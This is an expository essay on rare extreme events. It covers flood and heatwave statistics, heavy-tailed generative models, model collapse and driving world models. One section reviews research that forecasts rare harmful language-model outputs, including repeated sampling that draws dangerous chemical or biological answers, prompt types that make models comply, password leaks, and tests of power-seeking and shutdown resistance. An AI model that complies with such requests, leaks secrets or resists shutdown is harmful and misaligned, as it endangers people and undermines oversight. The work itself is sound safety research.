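In their basic form, both results assume a process that does not change over time. If the climate warms or a city paves over the land upstream, past floods come from a different distribution than future ones. Statisticians can let the curve shift over time, for example with greenhouse gas levels, but they must then choose a rule for the shift and estimate it from the same short record.

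Extrapolation also assumes that the mechanism behind the recorded events will produce the largest ones too. Suppose rain causes all the floods on record, and a hurricane reaches the valley once in 200 years on average. There is an 88% chance that 25 years of data include no hurricane. The fitted curve may describe rain floods well and still give a 1,000-year level that is far too low, because about five hurricanes are expected in that time. More data on rain floods would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the estimate but would not correct this error.

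### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave in western North America broke temperature records and killed hundreds of people, possibly more than a thousand. Portland, Oregon, reached 46.7°C, 5°C above its previous record. Extreme value distributions fitted to heat data usually have a negative shape parameter, which gives them an upper limit on temperature. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) notes that in two earlier studies, the limit calculated from pre-2021 data was lower than the hottest temperatures stations measured during the heatwave. According to *The record-shattering 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* (Fischer, 2023), the expected wait for such a heatwave is infinite if the climate is treated as stable, and its probability is still zero or nearly zero when warming is taken into account.

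One of the two teams also tried including the heatwave in its data. With the heatwave included, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* that such heat occurs about once in 1,000 years in today's climate. Using climate models as well, they concluded that it would be at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. They warned that the temperatures were too far outside the record for anyone to say with confidence how rare the event was.

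To find out whether the method or the data was at fault, Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, tested the method on simulated climates, where they could calculate the right answer. They pooled 84 runs of one climate model and 90 of another to find the 100-year temperature, then fitted curves to 71-year stretches of single runs. Their paper *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (2023) reports that estimates of such temperatures from short records are generally too low, which makes rare heatwaves look rarer than they are. The bias shrinks as records get longer, but climate change has made it worse in recent decades.

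Another problem is that researchers studied June 2021 because it was extreme, so their data end at an unrepresentative moment. Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, compare this to stopping an experiment as soon as a striking result appears. Intuitively, the final event looks too ordinary if it is included in the data and too exceptional if it is left out. Zeder and colleagues also found bias when they included the event. The choice of region matters too, and Malinina and Gillett (2024), in *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought*, criticize earlier studies for using arbitrarily drawn rectangles.

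Even the sign of the shape parameter is open to dispute. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits a generalized Pareto distribution to Portland's temperatures and finds a heavy tail with no upper limit. The fit implies that such heat should occur there once in 300 to 1,000 years.

The most ambitious approach is to borrow data from neighboring places. Risser and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, collected yearly maximum temperatures from 7,992 weather stations worldwide. They set aside about 1,500 readings that were at least four standard deviations above a typical yearly maximum, fitted curves to the rest, and checked whether each extreme reading fell below the upper limit those curves implied for its station and year. When they fitted each station separately, with greenhouse gases as the only influence on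 the trend, just 16.2% of the extreme readings were very likely to be below the limit. Adding other climate influences, such as El Niño, lowered the figure to 11.8%, because a single station has too little data to estimate so many effects. A model that pooled nearby stations, and accounted for the fact that they often share the same heatwave, raised it to 85.7%. For example, a station near Nanaimo, British Columbia, reached 38.0°C in 2021. The separate fits implied that this reading was unlikely to be possible, while the pooled model put it safely below the limit.

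Pooling clearly helps, but a model can pass this test by setting its ceilings high. The pooled model also gave the withheld readings a higher probability, but all of those readings were extreme, so that comparison couldn't penalize a model for predicting too much extreme heat. On the data used for fitting, the simplest model scored best. Estimates of the human influence also differ widely. The pooled model's best estimate is that greenhouse gases have made heat like the Nanaimo reading about six times as likely. Philip and colleagues estimated a factor of at least 150, although the two figures cover different areas and define the comparison differently.

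The assumption of a common mechanism seems to have held up better than the ceilings did. The heat built up under a strong, persistent ridge of high pressure, with clear skies close to the longest day of the year. According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), past heatwaves had similar ingredients, and this one stood out because several of those ingredients were exceptionally strong. *Explaining the unexplainable* adds that the air was already unusually warm because moisture condensing over the Pacific a few days earlier had released heat into it. The heatwave therefore mostly involved new values of familiar ingredients, and perhaps a new combination of them.

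Physical models could also produce the heatwave. Forecast centers predicted the heat several days ahead, and Eos' *Characteristics of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* describes work by McKinnon and Simpson in which a climate model generated similar events in the region, though rarely. Capping a simulator's temperatures at the statistical ceiling would have excluded a heatwave that was physically possible.

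### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette thinks many of the largest events have a mechanism of their own. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) examines city sizes, the sounds of materials cracking, turbulence, financial losses, epileptic seizures and earthquakes. Sornette argues that in each case most events follow a power law, a heavy-tailed curve on which doubling the size always divides the frequency by the same factor, but a few extremely large ones do not. He calls these dragon kings and associates them with tipping points, at which a system starts to behave differently. In a financial bubble, for instance, investors copy one another and borrow to buy more, until falling prices force them all to sell.

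If this is right, a curve fitted to small and medium events will underestimate the largest ones, no matter how long the record is. Sornette also sees reason for optimism, because a system approaching a tipping point may show warning signs.

Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, describe and reject the view that a single power law covers events of every size. On that view, a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop growing, so it differs only in size and nobody can predict it.

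A flood's size alone is weak evidence of whether it was a dragon king. Suppose one of the river's 50 recorded exceedances reached 300 centimeters. If the shape is zero, a 25-year record has only about a 0.2% chance of including a flood that high, which suggests that something unusual caused it. If the shape is 0.2, the chance is about 19%, and the flood needs no special explanation. Fifty exceedances are too few to distinguish these shapes, so the case for a separate mechanism has to rest on other evidence, such as a breached dam upstream.

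The result can also depend on what counts as one event. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette measures a market crash as a whole run of losses instead of a single day's fall, and says that the largest runs then form a separate class. Measuring whole runs seems reasonable because a panic can last for days, but a researcher who can choose the measure after seeing the data has more chances to find outliers. Sornette also cites successful warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before major falls in Chinese stocks, but these are hard to assess without knowing how many warnings were false alarms.

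### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A language model may answer thousands of test prompts safely and then receive billions of prompts from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used extreme value theory to estimate how dangerous the worst of the users' prompts would be.

Their method needs a measure of how close each test prompt came to causing a failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails to get a harmful answer once might succeed on the thousandth try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model complied with only 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words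 partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Jones and colleagues therefore work with p, the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behavior, and convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The researchers assume that the highest scores have a tail with a shape parameter of zero, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the expected highest score by the same amount. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a failure and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros halves from eight to four between those two prompts, a tenfold step in rarity. Each further tenfold increase in prompts should halve it again, so the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should have a 1 in 100 chance and the most dangerous of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. In practice, the researchers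 fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Fixing the shape parameter at zero avoids estimating it from a small sample, but the forecast will be wrong if the tail curves. Jones and colleagues justify the choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, which makes it worth trying but doesn't prove it correct.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each topic, then calculated how likely each of four Anthropic models was to produce a particular harmful sentence in response to each prompt. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude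 (a factor of about 250) when they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the bell curve forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer would usually get a useful forecast but couldn't tell which forecasts were badly wrong.

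A smaller test counted how many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's actual answers contained a key piece of dangerous information. When no test prompt had more than a 50% chance of eliciting that information but a later prompt did, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though its answers may not match what it would do in a real situation.

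Deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a real one could be millions of times larger. Test and deployment prompts also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and that users find new uses for it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. Its forecasts of the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models tested. One possible reason is that real users' prompts are more varied than prompts that one model writes from fixed instructions.

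Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the error to chance, since ten scores are a small sample, and part to curvature in the tail. The forecast can also be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. In their example, one type of prompt occurs once in 100 million prompts and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of one million prompts would probably include none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. As in the hurricane problem, a forecast based only on common prompts can't account for the rare ones if the common prompts' scores carry little information about them.

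Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, measured the error of the forecast and trained the model to reduce it. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. In an early version, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%, because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. They then blocked changes that would directly raise a prompt's risk. The training still needs examples of the rare prompts, and they tested the method only on kinds of prompt included in the training.

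Other recent work measures rare failures directly. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its harmful answers and use importance sampling to calculate how often the unaltered model would give them. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and shifts sampling toward partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, much as climate scientists copied simulated summers that were heading for a heatwave.

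Direct estimates can also improve the forecasts. Jones and colleagues mostly relied on the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk in the other 70%. However, the second group was only 2.3 times as large, and a random split probably put versions of the same request in both groups. The result supports the new estimates of p more than it supports extrapolation to a much larger deployment.

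### Sizes without content

A fitted tail can produce synthetic data very cheaply. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates:

exceedance = (σ/ξ) × (u^(−ξ) − 1)

For the river with a shape of 0.2, a draw of 0.001 gives 298 centimeters above the threshold, or a flood of 398 centimeters. The program could produce a million floods this way in seconds, but each would be a single number that doesn't show which streets flood or whether a levee breaks. To get those details, an engineer has to put the number into a physical simulator, or use a generative model that takes the flood's size from such a formula and learns the rest from real examples.

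A curve fitted to earlier power failures might have predicted San Francisco's thousands of dark traffic signals, but not the backlog of requests to Waymo's human helpers. Similarly, developers can forecast that one prompt in 100,000 will probably get a dangerous answer from a language model, but not which prompt. They also have to name the behavior before they can calculate its probability, so they cannot use the method to find one they have not thought of.

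## Generative models trained to produce extremes

Generative models can supply details that a fitted tail distribution leaves out, because they learn whole maps, images or price histories from examples. Most of them transform random noise into samples. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a neural network called the generator turns a list of random numbers into a sample, while a second network learns to distinguish samples from real data. Training adjusts the generator until the second network can no longer tell them apart. Diffusion models also start from noise. Trained in the usual way, these models mostly produce ordinary samples, so researchers have tried several ways to make them produce extreme ones.

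### Why ordinary generators neglect the tail

Training programs usually score a model by its average performance, so mistakes about rare events barely affect the score. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, show this for a common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights each discrepancy by how often the outcome occurs. Suppose floods occur on 1 day in 1,000, but the model produces them on only 1 day in 10,000. That error adds 0.0014 to the divergence. Mistaking a 50% chance of rain for 53% adds 0.0018, so correcting this small error about rain lowers the divergence more than correcting a tenfold error about floods.

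The other cause is how the generator turns noise into samples. The noise usually follows a bell curve. Suppose a river's floods have a heavy tail, where a flood twice as large is a quarter as likely, and a simple generator's output rises in proportion to its noise. If the generator gets the 1-in-1,000 flood right, that flood corresponds to a noise value of 3.09. A flood twice as large needs a value of 6.18, which a bell curve produces about once in 3 billion draws, whereas the real river has a 1 in 4,000 chance of a flood that size.

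Using a more complicated network doesn't solve this problem. *Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) analyzes networks built from the most common components. These networks divide the space of possible noise into a finite number of regions and are linear within each. A straight line going outward in any direction eventually enters a last region and stays there. From that point on, the network only stretches and shifts the bell curve, so the output has the same kind of tail as the noise.

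*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves more generally that a map T cannot turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed data if it is Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds some number M. If the noise z has a light tail, the average of e^(λ|z|) is finite for some positive λ. The size of the output, |T(z)|, is at most |T(0)| + M|z|, so the average of e^((λ/M)|T(z)|) is also finite. If the output were heavy-tailed, that average would be infinite for every positive number in place of λ/M.

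Noise with an upper limit is even worse, because the output is then limited too. Huster and colleagues trained a GAN with such noise on data from an unbounded, heavy-tailed distribution, and every sample they generated fell between −15 and 15.

These results describe the far end of the tail. Within the range of its training data, a flexible network can fit whatever pattern is there. Chang and Sapsis trained flow matching models, close relatives of diffusion models, on detailed rainfall maps covering periods from six months to 25 years. The model trained on six months of data badly underestimated the tail. With more data, the model's tail grew heavier, and with all 25 years it fell off at about the right rate. An ordinary generator can therefore learn the extremes in a long record. The mathematical limit matters for events beyond that record, which include many crises.

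### Asking for an extreme

One fix is to give the generator the desired event size as an input. *ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi, 2020) does this for daily rainfall maps of the United States, measuring how extreme a day is by its total rainfall. Its training data covered about 2,550 days from 2010 to 2016, few of them extreme.

They moved this training set toward the tail in ten rounds. In each round, they trained a GAN on the current set, kept the wettest 75% of the remaining real days, and filled the rest of the set with the wettest maps the GAN had produced. After ten rounds, only about 144 real days were left, and the other 94% of the set was synthetic.

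Bhatia and colleagues then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the rainfall totals and trained a final GAN that takes a total as input and is penalized when its output doesn't match. If a user asks for a 1-in-10,000 day, the program reads the total off the fitted curve and passes it to the generator. Seven years of records would probably contain no such day, so the network generates only the pattern of rain, using the total from the curve.

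On average, the maps missed the requested total by about 3%. Bhatia and colleagues also compared them with real days from 2017 to 2020 that were wetter than 95% of the training days. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower is better, the new maps scored 0.024 and the wettest maps from an ordinary GAN scored 0.041. This is good evidence that the method produces realistic wet days of a kind that occurs several times a year. There is much less evidence that the 1-in-10,000 maps are realistic, because there were hardly any real days to compare them with.

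Bhatia and colleagues also timed how quickly the ordinary GAN could produce extreme maps, by generating maps until some were wet enough. It took 7.6 seconds to find 100 maps at the 1-in-100 level. At that pace, it should have produced more than 4,000 maps at the 1-in-1,000 level in an hour, but it produced none. They present this as a matter of efficiency, but it also suggests that the ordinary GAN made such days far too rare, unless the fitted curve had set the required total too high.

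### Changing the noise

If light-tailed noise causes the problem, an obvious remedy is heavy-tailed noise. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe HTGAN, which draws its input noise from a heavy-tailed distribution instead of the bell curve used in a standard GAN. Its developers proved that it can approximate how strongly extremes in different variables are linked, such as whether two rivers tend to flood at once. According to the survey, HTGAN captured extremes significantly better than light-tailed GANs on artificial and real datasets. *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows* (2022) proves that, under a technical condition, heavy-tailed noise also produces heavy-tailed outputs in normalizing flows, which are generators built from reversible steps.

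Pareto GAN matches the weight of the tail to the data. It first estimates the shape of the data's tail, then draws the generator's input noise from a generalized Pareto distribution with that shape. The paper proves that the output's tail has the same shape, provided the output has no upper limit. Raising an output to a power β multiplies its tail's shape parameter by β, so one generator can produce wind and rain with different tails.

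Heavy tails also disrupt training. When the tail's shape parameter is 1 or more, the average of the data is infinite, and so are the usual distances between real and generated data. A single enormous example can then distort a whole round of training. Huster and colleagues replace the distance |x − y| with |x − y|^(1/γ). If γ is larger than the shape parameter, the average distance is finite, and large outliers still help the generator improve.

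"Pareto GAN" used four real datasets: the pauses between 136 million keystrokes, daily views of Wikipedia articles, the number of connections per user in a social network, and daily price changes of large American stocks. It trained on less than a tenth of each dataset and tested on most of the rest, so that the test data would contain larger values than the training data. It measured the largest gap between the real and generated distributions, which mostly reflects common values, and separately the area between the two tails on a logarithmic plot. This split fairly tests extrapolation, but only to events perhaps ten times rarer than those in the training data. All four datasets are also far larger than any flood record. For a river with 50 recorded exceedances, the tail shape that a Pareto GAN needs would be very uncertain.

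*Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey et al., 2024) applies the same fix to diffusion models, replacing the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which has a setting for how heavy the tail is. The paper reports that this estimated the tails of high-resolution weather data better than standard diffusion models did. Someone still has to choose the setting, which plays much the same role as the shape parameter in a Pareto GAN.

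### Scoring the consequences

Another approach changes what the generator's score measures and keeps the noise the same. Tail-GAN, which Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues introduced in 2022, simulates market prices for risk managers, who care more about how much a portfolio could lose than about whether prices look realistic. Two standard measures of potential loss are value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only in, say, the worst 5% of periods, and expected shortfall, the average loss in those periods.

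Tail-GAN's training runs a set of trading strategies on the generated prices and scores the generator by how closely the strategies' value at risk and expected shortfall match those on real prices. Its developers reported that, in tests on artificial and market data, it captured the tail risk of fixed and actively traded portfolios better than other generators.

This trains the generator for something a user needs, but the user has to know which strategies matter. A generator can match the losses of every strategy in its training and still misestimate the losses of one that fails in a different way. Averages over the worst 5% of days also depend mainly on moderately bad days, because there are far more of those than crashes.

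### Training on generated data

ExGAN trains on its own output for ten rounds, a practice that became known a few years later for degrading models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described this effect, which they called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of models, each on the previous model's output. The models lost the tails of the original distribution first, and later models produced an ever narrower range of outputs.

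Sampling explains why rare events disappear first when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose each training set contains 1,000 examples, and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its set. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the first set. Once it is absent, no later model can produce it. After ten rounds, the chance that the event has disappeared is about 84%.

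That result now looks mainly like a warning against replacing all the real data with each generation's output, which is when the damage is worst. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers add each generation's output to the real data instead. In a linear model, this keeps the error below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, whereas replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations.

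ExGAN is somewhere in between. It discards most of its real data but always keeps the wettest real days, which an ordinary series of models would lose first. However, keeping them does not increase the number of real extremes.

### Extremes missing from the training examples

Chang and Sapsis, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consider a harder case, in which the training examples contain no extremes. They begin with a theorem about an input x, such as a coarse weather map, that leads to an output y(x), such as the highest rainfall anywhere in the region. E is the set of inputs that lead to extremes, and its probability is at most δ. If there are no more than ln p / ln(1 − δ) independent examples, the chance that none of them falls in E is at least p. For δ = 1/1,000 and p = 95%, the limit is 51 examples.

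When no example falls in E, the theorem sets a minimum for the remaining error:

W₁(true outputs, model's outputs) ≥ (1 − C) × |net error from inputs in E|

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The net error from E is the model's error on extreme inputs, weighted by how often they occur. C is the net error on ordinary inputs divided by the net error on extreme inputs, and the theorem assumes C is below 1.

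The proof uses the fact that the distance W₁ is at least as large as the difference between the averages of the two distributions. That difference is the net error from E plus the net error from everything else, which can cancel at most a fraction C of the error from E. Suppose the model underestimates peak rainfall by 200 millimeters on 1 day in 1,000. This contributes 0.2 millimeters to the difference in averages. If C is 0.25, at least 0.15 millimeters of that difference remains, so W₁ is at least 0.15 millimeters.

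The assumption about C comes close to stipulating that the model does well on ordinary days and badly on extreme ones, so the conclusion that its outputs have the wrong distribution is unsurprising. The theorem is more useful for suggesting a fix. If the distance W₁ consists mostly of error on the extremes, reducing W₁ should reduce that error. Chang and Sapsis also prove a version of this, but it requires the errors on extreme inputs to be mostly in one direction, such as too low. Otherwise a model could get the distribution right while being wrong about every individual storm.

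Their method, which they call η-learning, adds a second term to the usual training score:

total loss = average error on the examples + λ × W₁(model's peaks, reference peaks)

Someone has to supply the reference distribution of peaks, and λ sets its weight. For single numbers such as peak rainfall, W₁ is easy to calculate by sorting both sets of peaks and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. Chang and Sapsis compare only the highest ranks, since the examples already cover ordinary days. They first train the network without the extra term, because an untrained network would rank the days almost at random and the term would then push ordinary days toward extreme values.

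### The rainfall experiments

Chang and Sapsis tested the method on 25 years of rainfall over part of the central and southeastern United States. Each of their 9,044 daily maps had 80 by 160 points. They made a coarse version of each map by keeping every tenth point in both directions, and trained a network to reconstruct the detailed map from the coarse one. They used only 180 pairs of maps for training, from the first half of 1999.

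The researchers used the true peaks of all 9,044 days as the reference and matched the top 1.1%, which is about 100 days' worth of peak values, without dates or places. During training, the program also ran the network on the coarse maps of all 9,044 days. So the network was given coarse maps of the worst storms and a list of how high their peaks should be, though it was never given a detailed map of those storms.

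In *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*, a story from the university's news office, Chu (2026) explains that the statistics came from the full record. The title's phrase "without extreme data" is therefore true only of the detailed maps.

The network trained with the added term closely matched the real distribution of peaks in the tail, while the one trained without it missed the extremes almost entirely. Its estimate of average rainfall above high thresholds also improved, although the training had not targeted it. But its maps of individual days became less accurate. Their typical error at each point rose by 8% over all days, and by 9% to 10% on the most extreme days. In one published example, the network produced an extreme storm on a day that had none.

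The ordinary network is therefore better for mapping a particular storm, while η-learning is better for producing a collection of storms with realistic peaks. The two results are compatible because a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place counts as an error twice, once where the rain should have been and once where it shouldn't. A network that smooths the peak away avoids the second error.

A simpler experiment shows that the method gives little information about where an unseen extreme lies. Chang and Sapsis built an artificial landscape with several peaks and gave the network the true distribution of heights and 100 sample points, none of them on one of the peaks. The network produced a high region, as intended, but 20 networks trained from different random starts put it in widely different places. Their spread was 3.99, while the true peak lies only 2.86 from the center of the landscape.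 The networks did hardly better than guessing, since 20 places picked at random from the distribution of inputs would have a spread of about 4.4.

Chang and Sapsis describe the outputs as candidate extremes and suggest using the disagreement between networks to decide where to run computationally intensive simulations next. They also acknowledge that matching a distribution does not identify the mechanism behind an extreme. The rainfall maps look plausible because the coarse map already shows roughly where the storm is and the network has learned what rain looks like from the 180 pairs. If the worst storms had a structure that appeared on none of those 180 days, the method would not reveal it.

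In most of the tests, the supplied tail was the true one. In one exception, Chang and Sapsis fitted an extreme value distribution to the peaks and deliberately made its tail heavier. The network then produced heavier storms, which they present as scenarios that depend on the assumption, not as evidence that such storms will happen. They also varied the supplied tail from too light to much too heavy. The typical error at each point rose steadily as the tail got heavier, by 21% in total, so it was lowest for the lightest tail, even though that tail was too light. Users therefore can't judge whether the supplied tail is right from the accuracy of individual maps.

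This matters for planners' questions. In Chu's story, Sapsis describes Hurricane Katrina as an event that happens every 30 to 40 years and asks how bad the once-in-100-years version would be. A 25-year record can't supply that level directly, so someone has to extrapolate it. The result depends on the shape of the tail, which a short record leaves very uncertain, and η-learning would produce a convincing map for any shape they chose.

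### Whether a generator adds information

Every fix described so far takes the heaviness of the tail from outside the generator. *Copula & Marginal Flows* (2019) explains why this is hard to avoid. The limit on a network's slope gives an upper bound on how heavy its tail can be, but finding the actual tail also requires a lower bound, which is generally unavailable. Someone who trains an ordinary generator therefore doesn't know how heavy its tail is, so the paper proposes building in a "tail belief" from the start.

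The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, makes precise the objection that a generator's only information comes from its data and its builders' assumptions. The river's record and the assumptions determine the generator, which produces the samples. Because the samples depend on the river only through the record, they can't contain more information about the river than the record does.

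Suppose a hydrologist builds a generator from the curve fitted to the river gauge's 50 exceedances, produces a million more and fits a new curve to those. The standard error of the shape parameter drops from about 0.14 to 0.001. But the new fit precisely estimates the generator's shape parameter, which may still be as far from the river's true value as before.

The objection is correct, but the generated samples can still be useful because users often can't directly use everything that went into the generator. In the rainfall experiment, the list of peaks had no maps, the coarse maps had no detail, and the detailed maps had no extremes. An engineer who wants to test a city's drains needs a detailed map of extreme rainfall. Generating that map adds no knowledge about the climate, but it puts what the engineer already knew into a form that a drainage model can use.

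Similarly, adding synthetic examples near the few critical ones in a learning system's training data can keep the critical examples from getting lost among the ordinary ones, the problem Liu and Feng described. The benefit is more efficient learning, which the inequality does not limit.

Training data can also cover regions beyond the one where the crisis is simulated. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* attributes the models' ability to predict such events to learning from other regions. These are forecasting models, but the same should hold for a generator. If a storm that would be new to one valley has already struck another, a generator trained on both could simulate it in the first. Its information about the first valley's extremes would then come from the second valley's record and from the assumption that storms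 work the same way in both.

The objection is therefore decisive for estimates of how often a crisis occurs, and only more data or better assumptions can overcome it. The samples may still be useful for training and stress tests, but researchers need experiments to find out.

### Tests on real extremes

To test whether synthetic extremes help, researchers set aside some real extremes, train one detector or forecasting system on the remaining real data and another on the same data plus synthetic samples, and compare the two on the extremes they set aside. They should also try simpler remedies, such as repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight. Otherwise they can't tell whether the generator helped more than any other way of emphasizing rare cases would have.

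Gu and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a later task, among other things, but many studies seem to check only whether the generated data resemble real data. Bhatia and colleagues propose using their rainfall maps for stress tests, but their experiments measure only realism and speed, and they acknowledge that the practical reliability of such tests needs more research. Chang and Sapsis compare distributions and maps but do not train another system on the results. Tail-GAN comes closer to measuring performance on a later task because it is assessed on the losses of trading strategies, which are what its users want to know.

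In *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data*, Yakout, Maiti and colleagues (2026) aim to improve the detection of tropical cyclones that strengthen rapidly. Their rarest class has 202 examples out of 140,514, so they trained a diffusion model to generate more, as wind maps of 16 by 16 pixels. The main result in their summary is an average log-spectral distance of 4.5 decibels, which measures how closely the generated maps match real ones in their mix of coarse and fine detail. This result doesn't show whether a detector trained on the generated maps would find more real storms.

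The rare class is also a questionable stand-in for the most dangerous storms. Yakout and colleagues call it equivalent to Category 4, but they define it as early-stage storms in one ocean with average winds of 50 knots, below the 64-knot threshold for a hurricane. A class can be rare because of where and when the data were collected, so more samples of it would not necessarily help a detector recognize violent storms.

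The scarcity of real extremes makes the proper experiment difficult. Suppose a team sets aside 50 of those 202 examples for testing. A detector trained on real data finds 35 of them, and one trained with synthetic samples finds the same 35 plus five more. That would be a large improvement, from 70% to 80%, but if the two detectors were equally good and differed on five examples, one of them would still find all five by chance about one time in 16. Several of the 50 examples may also show the same storm, which would weaken the evidence further. The generator also cannot learn from any real extremes that the team saves for the test.

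## Scenarios written by world models and language models

Developers of rainfall and storm generators have few extreme events to train on, but a model can also learn about the world from data collected for other reasons. A world model generates an environment, often as video, and updates it in response to actions. Developers can train it on videos of almost anything, including fires and floods that no driverless car has encountered. Language models learn from text, which includes accident reports and disaster novels. Both kinds of model could therefore generate crisis scenarios that are missing from a company's own records.

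### From general video to a driving simulator

During training, a video model typically gets part of a clip and has to generate the rest. The network learns whatever regularities help it match real clips, without anyone programming in gravity or traffic rules. In an interactive world model, each new frame also depends on an action, such as turning left, so a user or an AI system can move through the scene while the model generates it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 does this at 24 frames per second and lets users change events by typing, according to the summary of the NeurIPS keynote talk *Genie 3*.

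In February 2026 Waymo announced a driving version of Genie 3, the Waymo World Model. Genie 3 had already trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo's engineers trained it further to generate what their cars' sensors would record, which means lidar as well as camera images. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions.)

Engineers can control the simulation with driving actions, for example to see what would have happened if a car had kept going instead of yielding. They can also move other road users, alter the road or set the traffic lights. Text is the most flexible control and can change just the weather or create an entire scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

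Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a raging fire, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. In others, the car encounters an elephant, a lion, or a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. Waymo says it can use Genie 3's general knowledge to explore situations its fleet has never observed.

The lidar output is harder to trust than the video. If the fleet has never recorded an elephant, the model has to rely on the relationship between images and laser measurements that it learned on ordinary streets. That probably works for an elephant, which is large and solid like a truck. It is less likely to work for a flood, because still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor. An engineer can't check the simulated lidar for a flood without real recordings of flooded streets.

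### What the developers have measured

Waymo's announcement gives no figures for the model's accuracy or its effect on safety. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted that the announcement had no benchmark results or independent evaluations. In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argued that a simulator has to react to the car, because the other drivers in a replay of recorded traffic ignore what the car does. This is a good reason to build an interactive simulator, but the piece doesn't measure how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes can't establish the model's accuracy or its effect on safety either, since that rate reflects everything the company does.

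Three months after Waymo showed the flooded cul-de-sac, it recalled 3,791 driving systems because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. In April, an empty Waymo car had entered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes recall documents that describe cars slowing but not stopping after they detect a flooded lane.

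The software could therefore detect the water but still make the wrong decision. More realistic images of floods would not correct this unless the simulator also modeled how deep water affects a car. If simulated cars could drive through floods as easily as puddles, training would reward the software for entering deep water. NHTSA did not mention simulation in its notice, so the recall is not evidence that the World Model failed.

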